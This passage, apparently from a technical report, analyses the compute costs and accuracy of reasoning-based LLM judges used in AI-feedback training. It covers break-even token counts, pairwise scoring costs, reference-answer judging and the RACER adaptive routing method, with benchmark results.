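| Haiku 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | 40 | 5 | 11,700 tokens |
| GPT-5.6 | Opus 5.5 | 2 | 6 | 250 tokens |

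The example's output multiple of 4 slightly favors reasoning, since the published multiples are 5 or 6. With a multiple of 5 and the same tenfold price ratio, the break-even point falls to 2,700 tokens, and the laptop judge would cost more than the large one. The price ratio matters more. A model that costs half as much as the alternative saves money only if its reasoning is very brief, whereas one that costs a fortieth as much can reason at length and still be cheaper.

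Longer inputs also favour the small judge, because the large judge costs more for every token it reads. If the council's report brought the Mill Street prompt to 6,000 tokens, the illustrative break-even point would rise to 13,500 thinking tokens. With a 500-token prompt, it would fall to about 1,100.

### Judges that run during training

A reasoning judge needs more compute when it scores responses during reinforcement learning, because it has to judge every response the assistant writes. Liu and colleagues used four machines, each with eight Nvidia A100 processors, to train an assistant, and another four to run the reasoning judge. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, so the judge used about 3,840 processor-hours, as much as training the assistant.

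The judge also had to be trained first, which took roughly 800 to 1,500 processor-hours for imitation and reinforcement learning together, estimated from the reported hardware and times. This excludes the time gpt-oss-120b took to write the examples. Each additional assistant then needs its own 3,840 hours of judging.

Comparing responses in pairs takes much more computation than scoring them one at a time. The training method samples eight responses to each request, which takes eight verdicts to score individually but 28 to compare in every pairing. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size. Liu and colleagues estimated that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long on the same hardware, and they did not run larger pairwise experiments. At that rate, a 120-hour run would take 30 days. A Constitutional AI pipeline avoids this extra computation because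 its preference model scores the assistant's responses without writing reasoning.

### Reasoning once per request

When many responses answer the same prompt, a developer can pay for the reasoning once and reuse it. Subramanian tested this with 16 responses per prompt. GPT-5.6 reasoned about the prompt and wrote one short reference answer, and the decision model Jev then checked all 16 responses against it. This cost $0.0051 per prompt, compared with $0.0827 when GPT-5.6 reasoned about every response and $0.1308 when Opus 5.5 did.

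On prompts with a single right answer, the cheap method's top choice was correct 90.8% of the time, against 91.2% for GPT-5.6 and 94.6% for Opus. The method fails when a request has no single right answer. On RewardBench 2's tests of precise instructions, a reference answer lowered Kev-4B's accuracy to 28%, compared with 50% with a checklist. A reference answer to the Mill Street question would show only one way of being balanced, so a judge that compared responses with it could reject equally good ones.

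### Reasoning only on some pairs

A developer can also save money by having the judge reason only when it is likely to help. *Reasoning Is Not Free* describes a router for this called RACER (Robust Adaptive Cost-Efficient Routing). Before the judge answers, the router uses a numerical summary of the request and both responses to choose between a direct and a reasoned verdict from the same model.

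To train the router, the researchers ran the judge both ways on labelled pairs and recorded whether each verdict was right and how many tokens it used. Without any allowance for changed inputs, the router solves this problem:

maximise average accuracy, subject to average cost ≤ C

Here C is the average compute budget per pair, measured in direct verdicts. If a reasoned verdict takes 5 times as much compute as a direct one and C is 2, the router can use reasoning on a quarter of the pairs, because 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2. During training, a multiplier penalizes compute use. It rises while the router is over budget, which pushes the router towards direct verdicts.

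A router can exceed its token budget when the inputs change. On WildGuardMix, a set of safety examples, Qwen3-4B's reasoned verdicts used 3.4 times as many tokens as its direct ones. On OffsetBias, another set of comparisons, they used 4.7 times as many. A router trained on WildGuardMix with a budget of twice the tokens of direct verdicts could reason on about 42% of pairs. If it reasoned on the same share of OffsetBias pairs, it would use about 2.5 times as many tokens as direct verdicts on average, a quarter over budget.

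RACER therefore plans for the worst mix of examples within a set distance of the training data:

maximise the lowest average accuracy over nearby mixes, subject to the highest average cost over nearby mixes ≤ C

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero when the mix has not changed. In practice, the program calculates accuracy with extra weight on pairs the router currently gets wrong, and cost with extra weight on expensive pairs. A temperature setting controls how much extra weight these pairs get. At a temperature of 1, a wrongly judged pair counts 2.7 times as much as a correctly judged one, and at 0.5 it counts 7.4 times as much.

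The team tested the two safeguards separately with a budget of 2. When the new inputs needed less computation than the training data, every router stayed within budget and the accuracy safeguard helped most. When the new inputs needed more, the computation safeguard consistently kept the router within budget but lowered its accuracy somewhat. On data like its training data, RACER matched and often beat the accuracy of reasoning on every pair, with about half the computation. It can be more accurate because reasoning sometimes turns a right verdict into a wrong one.

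The table shows combined results on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench, none of which were used to train the router. The budget was 4, and costs are multiples of the cost of each judge's own direct verdict.

| Judge | RACER accuracy | RACER cost | Best other router | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 72.2% | 3.6 | 71.6% | 3.4 |
| 4B | 85.8% | 3.4 | 84.7% | 3.4 |
| 8B | 90.0% | 3.9 | 88.9% | 3.4 |

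RACER's lead over the other routers is about a point or less, and with two of the judges it also used more compute. The differences between judge sizes are much larger, so a router reduces the compute a small judge needs but doesn't make it match a larger one. In a separate test with the 4B judge, raising the budget from 2 to 3 added 1.2 points of accuracy, and raising it from 3 to 4 added nothing.

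RACER chooses only between two modes of one model, but a router can also send difficult pairs to a larger judge. By sending its least certain pairs to Opus, pplx-decider matched Opus on instruction following, and Subramanian put the cost at 21% of using Opus alone. The method depends on a confidence threshold that suits the new data. With Jev on RewardBench 2, the threshold chosen on a development sample sent no pairs to Opus, and Subramanian concluded that a developer would need a few hundred labelled examples from the intended task.

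RACER's protection against changed inputs is also limited. It only reweights examples already in the training data, so it offers no guarantee for a kind of comparison missing from that data, such as one made under a newly adopted principle. For AI feedback, the router would also have to take the principle as input, since the same two Mill Street responses may need careful checking under a principle about balance and almost none under one about politeness. Like a probe, the router would need verdicts with known right answers.
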